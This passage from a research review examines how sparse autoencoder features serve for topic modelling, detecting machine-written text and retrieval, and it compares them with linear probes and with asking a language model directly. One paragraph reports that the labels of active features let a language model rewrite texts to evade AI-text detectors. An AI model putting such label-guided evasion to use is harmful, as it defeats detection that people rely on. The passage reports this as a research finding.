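Features can also sort documents by a chosen quality. Ordinary embeddings sorted 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems into groups about money, time and counting. Features related to step-by-step reasoning instead grouped the solutions by how they were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". However, these groups were less distinct. A language model given only descriptions of the groups matched 55 to 75 per cent of solutions to the correct feature-based group, compared with 42 to 98 per cent for the embedding-based groups.

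*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that uses features to explore a classifier's mistakes. For example, it can rank features by how often the articles that activate them are about technology but classified as business. Five doctoral students tried the tool and liked it overall, but some doubted the quality of the SAEs because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their activity with new text. The trial had no comparison with another method.

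### Features as topics

Topic models describe each document in a collection as a mixture of themes. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE does the same. Suppose a document's embedding *D* is a sum of topic directions, the columns of *W*, with strengths *a*, plus random noise of variance σ². If large total strengths are exponentially unlikely at a rate β, the most probable strengths are those that minimise

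$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1$$

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²β. The derivation assumes that topics contribute independently and that each contribution is small. On this view, a feature is one of several themes that together explain a text, so a single feature may not mark a concept cleanly.

To test the idea, the researchers trained SAEs on document embeddings from five collections, including news, reviews and tweets, and merged the 3,072 features into 50 to 500 topics. A language model rated how well the top 20 words of each topic belonged together, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 50 topics, the SAE scored 77, compared with 70 for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the scores were 71 and 60. In a second test, a judge had to find an unrelated word mixed in with five words from the same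 topic. With 50 topics, the judge succeeded in 54 per cent of cases for the SAE and 45 per cent for the best alternative. Guessing would succeed in 17 per cent.

Only two of the eight alternatives also used embeddings, but the SAE beat both. The results are good evidence that SAEs can summarise what a collection contains, but weaker evidence that they can find a particular sentence, because the SAEs read whole documents and the main tests rated lists of words.

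### Detecting machine-written text

Features outperformed a simpler method at telling machine-written text from human text, even though this is a known task with plenty of labels, where the results above would suggest little advantage. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) added up each feature's activations over a text and trained a classifier on the totals. It beat the same type of classifier trained on Gemma-2-2B's average vectors, and layer 16 of 26 worked best. But the totals also reflect text length, which may explain part of the gain.

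The features that worked across many subjects and models responded to needlessly complex sentences, confident claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. Published labels described two of them as being about mathematical expressions and diabetes, so a search of the labels would not have found them.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested features on texts from sources outside the training data. They took each feature's maximum activation at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and trained a logistic regression on these values. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. The last three columns are for new sources.

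| Detector | Same source | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned for the task | 98.9 | 77.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| About 930 measures of style and grammar | 36.2 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Published SAE features | 84.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| The same, only features with reliable labels | 75.5 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |

The fine-tuned model detects better than the features on familiar sources but worse on new ones. The features' advantage on new sources could come from leaving the language model unchanged, in which case a linear probe on the unmodified model's own vectors would have it too. The comparison doesn't include such a probe. In the last row, the detector uses only features whose labels predicted their activity well, so that people can read it. This restriction lowered detection by between 8 and 21 points, but training the SAEs further on the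 task's texts avoided most of that loss.

Every trained detector was almost perfect on a collection of scientific peer reviews. In the detector built from a fine-tuned model, one of the strongest features marked double colons after bold headings, and it was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Other features marked the words "potential" and "thorough", while "seems" and "I" at the start of a sentence pointed to a human author. With the published SAEs, the strongest features on general text included some that marked HTML code and software licences. This suggests that even the detector that did well on new sources partly recognised where texts came from.

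The labels also helped to fool the detectors. When Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite machine-written texts to sound human, at most 8.7 per cent of the verdicts changed. When they gave the model the labels of the active features and repeated the rewriting three times, 60 to 100 per cent changed. The labels therefore describe things that affect the verdict, although in an informal check about half of the sampled labels were broader than their features.

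This task is to determine how a text was written, so wording is legitimate evidence. But a detector for changes of plan would be a failure if it were built from features for "potential" and double colons.

### Why both sets of results can hold

A common explanation is that detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one are different tasks. A feature detector flags tokens where $w \cdot x$ is large enough, where $w$ is the feature's direction and $x$ is the token's activation. A linear probe can use any direction, including the feature's, so with enough suitable examples and the same pooling, the best probe detects a known concept at least as well as the best feature.

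SAE classifiers gave no average improvement, even with only two examples. In theory, features should do better than a probe when examples are few, because choosing one of 65,536 features takes only 16 bits of information, while a probe has to set 4,096 weights.

Feature detectors need no labeled examples, but that alone can't be their advantage, because a language model asked directly needs none either. In AxBench, the language model scored 0.929, and a feature chosen by its description scored 0.695. That comparison is from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

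SAE features let a user check documents for many properties without writing a question for each one. The toolkit's dictionary has labels for 61,521 features. Asking a language model about each one in 1,000 documents would require more than 61 million answers, but the SAE scores them all in one pass. This fits the toolkit's results on unexpected differences and combinations, where a user doesn't know what to ask.

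Retrieval is a partial exception, because the user names the concept. Jiang and colleagues searched six collections of 10,000 texts for qualities such as tone or style of reasoning, and features matched or beat embeddings on most of them. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", embeddings returned a text about loops, while features returned a text that repeated itself. The method combined several features that a language model helped choose. It did best on texts like those used to train the SAE.

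The two groups of studies also differ in the strength of their baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* looked hard for strong ones, while Jiang and colleagues tested their method of comparing collections against only two alternatives, both adapted from earlier work with language models. A simple comparison of word frequencies might have found some of the same differences, especially between film genres. Using features for exploration is therefore promising, but the evidence for it has been tested less thoroughly than the evidence against using them for detection.

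### Choosing a method and reporting a comparison

If a user can define the concept and afford to have a language model read the text, asking the model directly is the best place to start. Reading a single transcript of 8 million tokens is often affordable. For a much larger collection, or one that keeps growing, training a linear probe on a few hundred varied sentences labeled by people or a language model is cheaper. Word counts are enough when people express the concept in a few fixed phrases.

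Features are the better starting point when the user doesn't yet know what to look for. Once the user finds a concept in the features, they can define it and switch to one of the other methods. Features also make sense when someone needs to check and remove individual parts of a detector, even if it means accepting somewhat lower accuracy.

A claim that a feature detects a concept should report at least the following:

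1. The results of a bag-of-words classifier, a linear probe and a language model asked directly, all on the same test sentences. The probe should use the same layer and be able to draw on the whole sentence, as the feature does.
2. Recall at a stated false alarm rate on ordinary text, with the number of sentences behind each figure.
3. Separate results for sentences that express the concept without its cues and for sentences that contain only the cues.
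4. How many labelled examples each method used, including those used to choose the feature, and how many features, layers and pooling rules the researchers tried.
5. The running cost of each method on the same text.

Suppose a feature finds 36 of 50 changes of plan that have no cues, a probe finds 38 and a bag of words finds 9, all at the same false alarm rate. The feature clearly does more than count words, but the gap between it and the probe could easily be due to chance. The choice between the feature and the probe would depend on whether the user needs to inspect the detector and which one is easier to set up.
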